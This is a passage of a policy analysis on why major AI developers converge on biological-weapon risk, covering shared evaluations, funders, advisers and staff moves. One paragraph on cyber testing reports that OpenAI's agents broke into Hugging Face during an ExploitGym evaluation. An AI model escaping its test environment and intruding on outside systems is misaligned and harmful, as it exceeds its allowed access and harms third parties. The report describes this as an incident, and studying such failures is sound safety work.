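When three companies rely on one test, a single fault in it can give all of them the same false alarm. Separate tests are safer, but they can still go wrong together if they share an assumption. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning practical laboratory skills, especially those that people gain from experience and rarely write down. All four of its High tests therefore measure troubleshooting or practical knowledge. SecureBio wrote one, FutureHouse wrote the original questions for another, Gryphon worked on a third, and OpenAI had scientists write the fourth. Using different writers protects OpenAI against a badly written question or a wrong answer, but not against the possibility that troubleshooting advice makes little difference to whether a novice succeeds.

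Some biosecurity specialists argue that making a weapon takes manual skill, which people acquire only by practice, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought both objections had some force and that the existing tests hardly addressed them. But they cautioned against relying too heavily on the objections, because many people already have access to suitable laboratories and virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as far more important than the other obstacles. If the sceptics are right, every company that relies on VCT is overestimating the danger for the same reason.

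A shared test could also lead companies to underestimate a model's risk. VCT covers only virology, so a model that was unusually helpful with bacteria might get an unremarkable score. The AI Safety Fund has paid for a test that might fill this gap. Nemesys Insights, a separate group, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, organised by the stages of an attack. When the Forum announced the project, the prompts still had to be reviewed to determine whether they were safe to release. The new test would add more independent information than another set of virology questions, though the money came from the same fund.

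VCT's answer key could also introduce the same error into every company's results. An answer counts as correct if a few virologists agreed on it, and SecureBio noticed some cases where the models consistently disagreed with the key. If the models are right in those cases, every company's score is a little too low. The comparison with human experts also depends on the same 36 virologists. OpenAI used their results to set its danger level at 31%, roughly what an expert in the top fifth would score. If those virologists rushed, or weren't used to the all-or-nothing scoring, every claim that a model "beats experts" on VCT is somewhat exaggerated.

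### Common failures in cyber testing

More than one company uses ExploitGym, an academic cybersecurity benchmark with 869 challenges in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In a serious failure in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. According to OpenAI, difficult ExploitGym problems were central to the incident. OpenAI has since used an updated version that keeps the model offline throughout, partly to make escapes less likely.

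Anthropic added ExploitGym to its own tests for Claude Opus 5. The Hugging Face incident involved OpenAI's agents, not Anthropic's, and each company is responsible for containing the models it tests. But a benchmark often comes with software and instructions for running it, so two companies that use them may end up with the same security weakness, even if their models are very different.

A shared test also gives more people the chance to find its faults. OpenAI found that the public grading software for SEC-bench Pro, another hacking benchmark, didn't reliably check whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI wrote a better grader and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. Other companies that had used the public version could have had unreliable scores without knowing it, and they can now benefit from the correction. By contrast, when OpenAI's private biology test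 gave away part of the answer, only OpenAI could have noticed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have used the same cybersecurity test but have different policies, which suggests that common tests aren't enough to produce common priorities. The test is CyScenarioBench, on which Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for its predecessor. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, while Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold.

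### Which came first, the tests or the priority?

A company that already regards biology as its most serious misuse risk will naturally hire people to test for it, so the number of biology testers working for the three companies could be entirely a result of their priorities. VCT, at least, was released long after all three had chosen biology. The biosecurity experts whom Anthropic and OpenAI consulted before writing their first frameworks are more likely to have influenced the choice.

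Specialist evaluators are also badly placed to rank dangers. SecureBio can tell a developer how well a model does on virology, and Irregular can do the same for hacking, but no common scale exists for comparing a VCT score with a successful attack on a database. The developer has to decide for itself which matters more, or ask someone with expertise in both fields.

The tests can still help to keep a priority in place. Having good biology tests available makes biological risk easy to measure, as OpenAI requires of any danger on its main list. Each new model then scores higher, which gives a company reason to pay for harder tests and stronger safeguards. This doesn't happen with nuclear weapons, which are much harder to test for. After a few years, a company would have far more evidence about biology than about nuclear weapons, even if it had started out equally worried about both.

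Hiring records would help show whether evaluators led companies to prioritize biology. If a company commissioned a test after its own staff had already decided to put biology first, the test is a result of that priority. If an evaluator approached a company that had shown no interest in biology, and the company then changed its plans, the evaluator was at least part of the cause. The Gryphon test looks more like the first case, since OpenAI says it built the test itself with Gryphon's help.

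### Scarce experts and correlated errors

The case for sharing tests is mostly practical. SecureBio needed 68 experts to write VCT and 36 virologists to provide a human baseline. If every developer had tried to do the same, they might have produced several mediocre tests that looked more independent than a shared one but weren't much more so, because the people writing them all knew one another. SecureBio also ran VCT for long enough to show that models were improving steadily, which no company could have shown with a private test that it replaced every year.

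These benefits are worth the correlated errors as long as companies don't rely on shared tests alone and outsiders don't treat several companies' results on the same test as independent evidence. If OpenAI and Google both report that a model beats virologists on VCT, the second report confirms that the result isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models. It doesn't help establish whether a model that beats virologists on VCT would enable a novice to make a weapon. A test based on a different idea of what stops an attacker would provide better evidence. One example is the trial that the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, are funding to see whether AI helps novices with real laboratory work.

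Developers could also get more out of their existing private tests by running them on each other's models. Ho and Berg observed that outsiders rarely learn how one company's model does on another's private test, such as how OpenAI's o4-mini does on Anthropic's acquisition trial. If Anthropic's expert teams tried the same problems with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI ran its unpublished experiments on Claude, outsiders could compare the two models on tests with different authors and assumptions. The companies would need to trust each other, or a third party, with versions of their models that have the safeguards turned off. OpenAI already gives SecureBio such versions.

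## Biosecurity nonprofits, think tanks and their funders

Before anyone writes a test, a policy organisation can help a developer decide which attacks to worry about. Six nonprofits and think tanks have some link to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least four have received money from the same foundation. Several of the six have also promoted the idea that chatbots could help people without scientific training make biological weapons, and all three companies' frameworks include some form of this idea.

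### Threat models, meetings and advice

Testers measure what an AI model can do, while policy organisations more often supply a threat model. This is an account of who might attack, what they would have to do, where they would probably get stuck and whether an AI model could get them past that point.

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink, then a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, based his threat model partly on the history of failed weapons programmes. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons, although its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant laboratory protocols. Sandbrink suggested that a chatbot able to troubleshoot experiments might have helped the scientist, but accepted that the cult failed for other reasons too.

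He also divided the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down into two kinds. A chatbot can't give anyone the muscle memory of using a pipette, but it might pass on the small adjustments that experienced scientists make to a protocol, because those can be put into words. Anyone convinced by this distinction will want to test models on troubleshooting, as OpenAI does. A threat model can therefore influence a company's test results even if its author never sees the AI model being tested.

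| Organisation | Documented link to the developers | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security nonprofit | Interviewed staff from all three in 2023; has received a grant from OpenAI | A 2023 report and the AIxBio Global Forum |
| RAND, an American research institute | Google DeepMind's framework refers to its scale of security levels; the Frontier Model Forum cites its research | A 2024 study of attack planning |
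| Center for AI Safety | The heads of all three signed its statement on extinction risk in May 2023 | The statement, and the Virology Capabilities Test with SecureBio |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | The Frontier Model Forum cited a 2024 paper by its staff and others | Policy advice, mostly for governments |
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | Belongs to NTI's forum, as Google DeepMind does | Standards for screening DNA orders |
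| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank | The Frontier Model Forum listed its version of the stages of an attack in December 2024 | Policy advice on extreme risks |

The last three organisations are linked to the companies mostly through meetings that others organised or footnotes in others' publications. Such links can spread ideas, but they are weak evidence that the organisations advised any of the companies directly.

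### NTI and its forum

NTI has the best-documented advisory role. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), written for NTI, draws on interviews with more than 30 people and names 27 of them. Of those 27, two worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. The list also includes Sandbrink, two people from RAND, a researcher from the Johns Hopkins center and two executives of Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that later helped write one of OpenAI's biology tests. Google DeepMind staff commented on a draft of the report.

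NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies* announced the report in London, alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. The report came out about six weeks after Anthropic published its policy, so it can't have influenced the policy's first version, although the interviews might have. It came out before OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. The developers' staff could also have influenced NTI, since the two sides were exchanging views.

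In their report, Carter and colleagues warned that a malicious person with little biological expertise could use a language model to learn about dangerous pathogens and find suppliers. They added that such a person would still need money, equipment, materials and laboratory skill. They also noted that experts disagreed about how serious the risk was and which AI tools posed the greatest risk.

They also recommended an international forum where developers and biosecurity experts could agree on safeguards. NTI held the forum's first meeting online on 10 and 11 April 2024, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the participants. The meeting may not have influenced the framework that Google DeepMind published five weeks later. The participants mainly discussed the forum's scope, structure and priorities, and Google DeepMind's staff had been talking to NTI about biological misuse since at least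 the previous autumn.

In June 2024 NTI gathered experts in Cambridge to discuss possible safeguards. They worked from NTI's draft *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024), which covered each stage of a model's development and use, from choosing its training data to monitoring it after release. The draft included specialised biological design tools and automated science as well as chatbots.

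The forum now has more than 25 members. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* names the 19 who wanted to publicise their membership, including people from Google DeepMind, RAND, IBBIS and Sentinel Bio, the nonprofit helping to pay for a laboratory trial with novices. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't on the public list. But according to Teran, a consultant to NTI, two of the forum's working groups brought together more than 50 experts, including some from major AI companies.

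One of NTI's newer groups could make the companies' common evidence less misleading. NTI set it up with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and with technical advice from SecureBio, to work out when biology tests from different countries and institutions are comparable. These tests measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards work or how much it helps people. None directly measures biological risk, as NTI (2026) states in its overview of the group. Developers who accept that point would be less likely to treat a high score on a shared test as proof of danger.

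OpenAI's funding makes NTI a less independent judge of the developers. OpenAI gave NTI a grant to build an international system for sharing warnings about AI and biosecurity. Scientific American reports that NTI was one of 14 recipients chosen from more than 400 applicants. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised OpenAI's precautions for ChatGPT agent as thoughtful and proactive. The praise may be deserved, but it would carry more weight if OpenAI had never funded NTI.

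### Who pays

The largest shared funder is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

According to its grant records, Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins center $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019, and gave the Center for AI Safety about $9 million in 2022 and 2023. It also gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. Longterm Wiki's *NTI*, an unofficial reference page, puts Open Philanthropy's support for NTI's biosecurity work at more than $29 million.

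At least four of the six organisations therefore have a common funder. The count leaves out the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and IBBIS, although IBBIS began as an NTI project and so may have benefited indirectly. The count also does not show how much each organisation depends on the money. $15 million is a small part of RAND's budget, but $9 million is a large sum for a young nonprofit like the Center for AI Safety.

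Published records can also understate how much funders overlap. Carter and colleagues thank Fidelity Charitable for supporting their report, but Fidelity Charitable manages charitable accounts for donors, so the acknowledgement doesn't show who originally gave the money.

Some funders have also donated to the developers or invested in them. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. These funders could have spread a concern about catastrophic misuse directly, as investors and donors, rather than through other nonprofits.

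Sentinel Bio funds research and also takes part in policy debates. It belongs to NTI's forum, and it endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), as did IBBIS and the Johns Hopkins center. These three endorsements may not be independent judgements, because one comes from a funder in the same small field. The other endorsers are more varied and include St Petersburg State University and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which are unlikely to owe their views to American philanthropists.

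The developers' own giving is newer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, OpenAI gives approved groups working on pandemic defences free access to the model, and SecureDNA, a nonprofit that screens DNA orders, uses it. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* reports that Google DeepMind has pledged $7 million for research on infectious disease in Asia. These programmes began long after the companies chose biology as a priority, so they are a result of that choice, but they may make the recipients more reluctant to criticise the companies.

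### What a common funder can do

A funder can make a field look more united than it is without changing anyone's mind. For example, if 30 of 100 biosecurity specialists think AI is a serious danger, a foundation that worries about AI might support 20 of those 30 and only 5 of the other 70. Then 80% of the funded specialists think AI is a serious danger, compared with 30% of the whole profession. The funded specialists have time to write reports and attend meetings, so a developer looking for advice will mostly meet them.

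The usual defence is that funders look for people who are already concerned. That is a good reply to the accusation that researchers sell their conclusions, but selection can mislead outsiders about what biosecurity specialists in general believe just as badly as bribery can.

The biosecurity profession is older than Open Philanthropy's funding, which began in the mid-2010s. The Johns Hopkins center dates from 1998 and NTI from 2001, and RAND has studied security since the 1940s. The other three organisations were founded after the funding began, and even the older ones changed with the money. Jaime Yassif, who co-wrote NTI's report, managed about $40 million of biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy before she joined NTI. According to her biography in the report, those grants "rebuilt the field".

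A common funder would be most damaging if it stopped funding organisations that reached unwelcome conclusions, or if those organisations expected it to. RAND's record is some evidence against that. After receiving money from Open Philanthropy, RAND published a study in 2024 in which teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

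### How the non-expert idea spread

Two papers from June 2023 claimed that language models lower barriers for people without expertise. One of them, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help with causing a pandemic. Soice and colleagues concluded from the groups' reports that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them.

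The exercise couldn't support such a strong conclusion. Nobody tried the same task without a chatbot, so it didn't measure uplift, and the students only made plans. Soice and colleagues acknowledged it was a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They also thought chatbots couldn't yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who conceived the study, had ties to both SecureBio and SecureDNA. The paper recommends outside testing of models, removing dangerous papers from training data and screening all synthetic DNA. SecureBio now offers developers outside testing and helps them remove dangerous papers from training data, and SecureDNA works on screening. Its authors therefore had an interest in the paper's recommendations, though people who believe screening is essential are also the most likely to set up an organisation to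 do it.

Sandbrink was more careful in his paper. He distinguished between language models, which might give existing capabilities to more people, and biological design tools, which might help experts make pathogens worse than any found in nature. He called many of these risks speculative, noted that the MIT exercise had no control group, and asked for studies comparing AI with the internet. Open Philanthropy was paying for his doctoral research at the time.

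The idea then appears in NTI's report of that autumn, OpenAI's December 2023 framework and Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework. Anthropic also had a threshold for "non-expert uplift" by May 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum called it an emerging consensus.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both covered the risk of novices creating known threats and experts creating new ones. This resembles Sandbrink's distinction, but either company could have thought of it without his paper, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun testing models for biological risk before it came out. The papers more likely gave the companies a clear public argument for a worry they already had.

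The same few people also appear in several of these sources. Nicole Wheeler commented on Sandbrink's draft, co-wrote the NTI report for which he gave an interview, and later joined NTI's forum alongside Google DeepMind. Esvelt also gave NTI an interview, then wrote another paper on pandemic risk with Soice and SecureBio's Mueller, among others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a much later study of what novices can do with AI, cites that paper. Treating Sandbrink, Soice and NTI as three independent sources would therefore mean counting some of the same conversations more than once.

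In a footnote to its description of the consensus, the Frontier Model Forum refers readers to three publications for "similar discussions". One is Sandbrink's paper, and another is RAND's study, which found no significant difference. The third, *AI and biosecurity* (2024) by Bloomfield and colleagues, argues that governments should evaluate advanced models and concentrate on those trained on biological data, whereas the thresholds mainly cover chatbots. None of the three provides evidence that language models had given non-experts significant help. The Forum doesn't claim that they do, and a plausible danger is enough to justify a threshold, but a hurried reader could mistake the citations for proof of such help.

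Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake and understate the possible risk. *Bio defenseless*, published by a technology investor's Air Street Press, asserts that neither OpenAI nor RAND found any added risk compared with using the internet. RAND found no significant difference, but its study had few teams and could have missed a modest one. OpenAI's early study of 100 people found slightly better scores among those using GPT-4, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

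By 2025 think tanks were also taking the idea from the developers. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tells American policymakers that models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. OpenAI had used that phrase about its own models in February 2025. If OpenAI now cited CSIS in support of its threshold, it would be relying partly on its own earlier claim.

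The developers seem to have chosen from the specialists' advice rather than adopted their whole agenda. In discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants worried about ordinary users with language models, while others concentrated on experts with specialised tools. NTI's report and Sandbrink's paper cover both dangers. The companies' common threshold concerns ordinary users with language models, the danger their own chatbots would cause.

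### The accusation of a captured agenda

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. Critics told him that the advisers drew attention towards hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, and that strict rules might favour the leading AI companies. (One of the five people who wrote NTI's report had earlier helped Horizon map biosecurity policy in Washington.) In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI the same year it received the $15 million.

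Politico's reporting is good evidence that one funder had wide access to the American government. It is weaker evidence about the developers, because they had been studying biology before most of those advisers arrived. It also doesn't show that the advisers were wrong.

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made a more specific criticism in November 2023. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn checked the biology sources in a paper from GovAI, a British research organisation, about the dangers of releasing powerful models openly. Most of them led back to the MIT classroom exercise. The best evidence came from Anthropic, which had not published its data. 1a3orn noted that Open Philanthropy had funded nearly all of the weak papers, and accused it of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

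1a3orn was largely right about the evidence of the time, because several citations that rest on one uncontrolled exercise add little to the exercise itself. The problem outlasted the first papers, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a critical review of the research, still judged the existing studies to be early and often speculative. The accusation about Open Philanthropy is weaker, because RAND, an organisation it funded, published a finding of no significant difference two months later.

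In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that people from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk formed a community that keeps itself going through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members then carry the same assumptions into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations. This would explain how similar priorities could arise at three companies without any of them copying another. But the paper is about AI safety in general, and its argument applies less well to biosecurity, because many of the biologists and security specialists who advise on pandemics did not come to the subject through this community.

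### Disagreement inside the field

These organisations publish much that weakens their own case, which a community that suppressed doubt would be unlikely to do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) described the present risks from AI and biology as low in April 2025, the month before Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards. It also complained that the government had given no guidance on which risks were most important to test for, so developers were choosing with advice from organisations like the center.

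The field agrees more about remedies. The center wanted the US government to enforce the screening of DNA orders, which its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes as one of its main recommendations. NTI, Sandbrink, and Soice and colleagues called for screening in 2023, and Google DeepMind now supports a bill to make it mandatory. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND's latest report sets out nine strategies for reducing the risk from AI-enabled weapons across a range of possible attackers. Screening would reduce the danger even from an attacker who had never used a chatbot, so people can support it while disagreeing about how much AI has changed the risk.

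GovAI, whose earlier paper 1a3orn had criticised, has since called for more attention to accidents. Its 2026 paper, *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, notes that assessments of AI and biology have largely concentrated on deliberate misuse. AI will let more people, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with no safety staff, attempt ambitious biological work. Most of them will mean no harm, but some may handle dangerous material badly. GovAI proposes, among other things, that developers require evidence of laboratory safety before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological abilities, and that a central registry record accidents and near misses.

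This would change what developers do, because a filter that looks for malicious requests won't stop a well-meaning amateur from making a mistake. Biology would keep its place among their priorities, though, and GovAI still treats catastrophic misuse as a danger that needs its own defences. Such disagreement is good evidence that people in the field can challenge one another about biological risk. It is much weaker evidence that they would tell a developer to put cyberattack or manipulation first, since few biosecurity organisations have the expertise to make that comparison or a grant to pay for it.

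## Staff movement between developers, evaluators and government institutes

People who worked on AI safety at one developer have founded another, joined a competitor or gone to test models for a government. Most of these moves either came too late to explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made biology a priority, or involved people who did not work on biology. The founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI staff is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it happened before any of the three had a safety framework.

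### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela was its vice president of safety and policy, according to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies for investors. They left in 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Fortune (2025) reports that they and several colleagues left partly because they worried that OpenAI was putting commercial success before safety. Palazzolo notes in *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for The Information, that all seven of the company's co-founders came from OpenAI. Other former OpenAI staff work in various Anthropic departments.

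Anthropic's founders could have brought from OpenAI a general belief that powerful models might cause a catastrophe and that developers should prepare early. They can't have brought a safety framework, because OpenAI published its first one three months after Anthropic did. The belief would help explain why both companies wrote frameworks, but not why both included biology.

Anthropic had chosen biological risk as a test project for its red-teaming by July 2023. In Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, the company mentioned researchers' calls to monitor national security risks, Dario Amodei's testimony to the Senate, and commitments announced at the White House that month, which named biosecurity and cybersecurity as major sources of risk. So by then Anthropic had public reasons to study biology that didn't depend on anything its founders had learned at OpenAI. (A company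 is unlikely to credit a competitor for its priorities, so the lack of any such credit is weak evidence.)

Anthropic's founders objected to how much weight OpenAI gave safety relative to commercial success. Someone can leave a company over that and still agree with former colleagues about which dangers are worst, so the quarrel doesn't show that they disagreed about misuse.

### Later moves

Three people who had led teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind took senior jobs at the new government institutes between October 2023 and April 2024. Jade Leung, OpenAI's governance lead, took a large pay cut to become chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), according to Time's *Jade Leung*. She had earlier helped found GovAI, and GovAI's *Jade Leung* lists a paper on evaluating models for extreme risks among her publications.

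Geoffrey Irving, who led a Google DeepMind team working on alignment (making models behave as intended), joined the British institute as a research director. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced the appointment in *Third progress report* (February 2024). Irving recalls in *Why I joined AISI* that he had also led a team at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI team leader, became head of AI safety at the US institute. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) describes his job as designing and running tests of advanced models that raised national security concerns.

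Jan Leike led safety research at OpenAI until May 2024, when he resigned and joined Anthropic. He complained that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At Anthropic he planned to work on overseeing advanced models and automating alignment research (Fortune, 2024), neither of which is mainly about people using a model to make weapons.

Dylan Scandinaro has worked at all three developers. Mint's *Things to move fast*, citing his LinkedIn profile, reports that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind from September 2022 to May 2025 and then joined Anthropic's technical staff. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) says he was listed as a member of an AI safety team there. In February 2026 he became OpenAI's head of preparedness. His time at Google DeepMind only weakly connects the companies' misuse policies, because he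 worked there on synthetic training data for Gemini.

His job at OpenAI matters much more, because the head of the preparedness team is well placed to influence the company's priorities. The team maintains OpenAI's safety framework and keeps its misuse safeguards on track, according to the company's job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*.

Some biosecurity specialists have also moved between the organisations. Jonas Sandbrink's 2023 paper separated the risks of chatbots from those of biological design tools. According to his biography from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, he has done research at Oxford, advised Google DeepMind on biosecurity, worked as a biological security adviser at the UK Cabinet Office and consulted for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Steph Guerra worked on biodefence policy at the White House and led strategic partnerships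 at the US institute, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, before leading a biosecurity study at RAND. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who co-wrote a study with SecureBio researchers on how much AI helps novices with biology, moved from the data company Scale AI to OpenAI in June 2026, Hindustan Times reports.

| Person | From | To | Date | Relevance to misuse priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
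| Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders | OpenAI | Anthropic | Left 2020, founded 2021 | Could have shaped the company's whole approach, but left before either had a framework |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK institute | October 2023 | Experience of AI governance and evaluations |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK institute | Announced February 2024 | Mainly an alignment researcher, but helped lead a body that tests for misuse |
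| Paul Christiano | Formerly OpenAI | US institute | April 2024 | Responsible for national security tests |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | May 2024 | Low, because he works on alignment |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | May 2025 | Low for his Google work; his exact safety role at Anthropic is unclear |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | OpenAI | February 2026 | High, because his team maintains the framework |
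| Chen Bo Calvin Zhang | Scale AI | OpenAI | June 2026 | Has studied how much AI helps novices |
| Jonas Sandbrink | Biosecurity research | Adviser to Google DeepMind | Not given | High, because he specialises in AI and biological misuse |
| Steph Guerra | US institute | RAND | By September 2026 | Studies defences against AI-enabled biological threats |

The table can't show how common such moves are. Journalists are more likely to report a senior hire from a competitor than a junior one from a university, and Anthropic alone has around 3,000 employees. A fair measure would require tracking everyone who had worked on misuse at these organisations, including people who stayed in their jobs or left the field, and comparing how often the organisations hired from one another and from elsewhere.

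### What people take with them

Employees normally can't take a company's private tests to a competitor, but they can take ideas about how an attack might happen. Sandbrink is the clearest example. The first two biological thresholds in Google DeepMind's framework resemble the distinction in his paper, and his advisory work for the company makes direct influence more plausible than the resemblance alone would. But his biography doesn't give dates for that work, so he may have started after the framework came out.

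Someone who has designed a test can propose a similar one to a new employer. Zhang's study tested whether novices with language models do better on biology tasks than novices with only the internet. If he suggested that comparison at OpenAI, the company might produce new data but still rely on the study's assumptions about which tasks matter. However, the Hindustan Times describes him as a research program manager and doesn't report that he works on biology.

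People who change jobs also keep their contacts. A new manager who needs a biology test within a month will probably call an evaluator they have worked with before. Two competing developers could therefore come to rely on the same evaluator without either knowing why the other chose it.

The frameworks leave each developer largely to judge what counts as serious, and that sense of seriousness is the hardest thing to trace as staff move between companies. Someone who has seen one company decide that a model was too dangerous to release without extra safeguards may use that decision as a guide at the next. Scandinaro, for example, joined Anthropic in the month it first activated its stronger protections. If he applied a similar standard at OpenAI, the two companies would become more alike without either changing its written policy. This is only a possibility, because nothing public shows how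 he judges individual models.

### Did the frameworks change afterwards?

If a new employee brought a former employer's priorities along, the new employer's framework should have become more like the former employer's at its next revision. This can be checked for three of the moves, using later versions of the new employer's framework.

| Move | New employer's framework afterwards | Closer to the former employer's? |
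|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI to Anthropic, May 2024 | In October 2024 Anthropic set key thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research | No clear move on misuse: OpenAI also tracked cyberattack and persuasion |
| Scandinaro, Google DeepMind to Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic narrowed its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons | No: Google still covers all four kinds, as well as cyberattack and manipulation |
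| Scandinaro, Anthropic to OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI still uses its framework of April 2025 | No change |

OpenAI was also concerned about biology before it hired Scandinaro. In 2025, it wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold for biology. After the hire, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "the changes we will need across our entire company", so further changes may follow. OpenAI has since rated a model Critical for cybersecurity, but it can't have borrowed that threshold from Anthropic because Anthropic doesn't have one.

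OpenAI also published the second version of its framework between the tenures of the two heads of preparedness named in press reports of Scandinaro's hiring. Aleksander Madry, who led the team when it began in 2023, moved to work on AI reasoning in 2024, and Scandinaro arrived almost two years later.

These results count against a large effect from the later moves, but three cases are too few to rule out a smaller one. Comparing published text also misses influence that prevents a change, if, for example, a new head of biosecurity persuaded a company not to relax its biological threshold. A positive result would have been weak evidence too, because Anthropic revised its policy four times in the first half of 2026, so almost any hire that winter would have come shortly before a revision.

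Nobody can run the same check on Anthropic's founding, because there was no earlier framework to compare. But if the founders were the main reason for the similarities, Anthropic and OpenAI should resemble each other more than either resembles Google, and the resemblance should have been strongest at the start. The first prediction is partly right. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to each other than to Google on inexperienced attackers, the second biological tier and the lack of a manipulation threshold, but OpenAI is closer to Google on cyberattacks.

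The evidence fits the second prediction less well. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, which the company didn't remove until April 2025, more than four years after the founders left. Anthropic added its second biological tier only in March 2025. Ideas carried over from 2020 don't explain this timing well. The companies may have grown more alike because of later contact or because they were solving the same problems.

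### Hiring after a priority is set

Companies often hire biosecurity specialists, as they do outside testers, because they have already decided that biology matters. In 2026 OpenAI advertised for a biosecurity policy manager to help develop threat models and work with outside experts. Google DeepMind advertised for a principal virologist with experience in research that could be used for good or harm.

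The people who fill these jobs can still help keep misuse a priority. Google DeepMind says in its advertisement that it prefers candidates who are active in national security or international biosecurity working groups, which makes sense because the job requires knowledge of dangerous research and of the people who regulate it. But if every developer hires from the same groups, new staff will tend to share the same professional assumptions. They may also be slow to tell an employer that it spends too much on their field.

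In-house specialists can also make a company's judgement more independent, because they can check an outside evaluator's advice. This benefit is smaller if the specialists used to work for the evaluator, or learned from the same few people as its staff.

Google DeepMind has weaker documented links through individuals than OpenAI and Anthropic have with each other, and apart from Sandbrink's advisory work, most involve people who didn't specialise in misuse. For instance, Pawan Mudigonda, whom the AI Security Institute lists as a research director, was previously a research scientist at Google DeepMind on the team behind AlphaEvolve, a coding agent. But the company has many links through organisations. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that it built more than 15 partnerships in a year with governments, biosecurity organisations and researchers. Its staff could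 therefore hear much the same advice as its competitors' staff without many of them changing jobs.

The British government has since announced an AI Biosecurity Lab that could bring specialists from all three developers into closer contact. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, a government text reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes an independent nonprofit that will recruit from industry and universities to improve the detection and treatment of disease. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, largely in computing, model credits and model access, and Google DeepMind's biosecurity experts will work with the lab on research. A scientist who later leaves the lab for one developer may already know the biosecurity staff at the other two.

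## Common laws, government testing and common evidence

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind deal with the same governments, and their models have improved at about the same pace. They could therefore all have prioritized biology without sharing any advisers. These common causes explain most of the overlap between the companies' lists of dangers, and probably the timing of their new safeguards in 2025. They explain less well why biology came first. Governments also took some of their own ideas from the same advisers and companies.

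### The White House commitments

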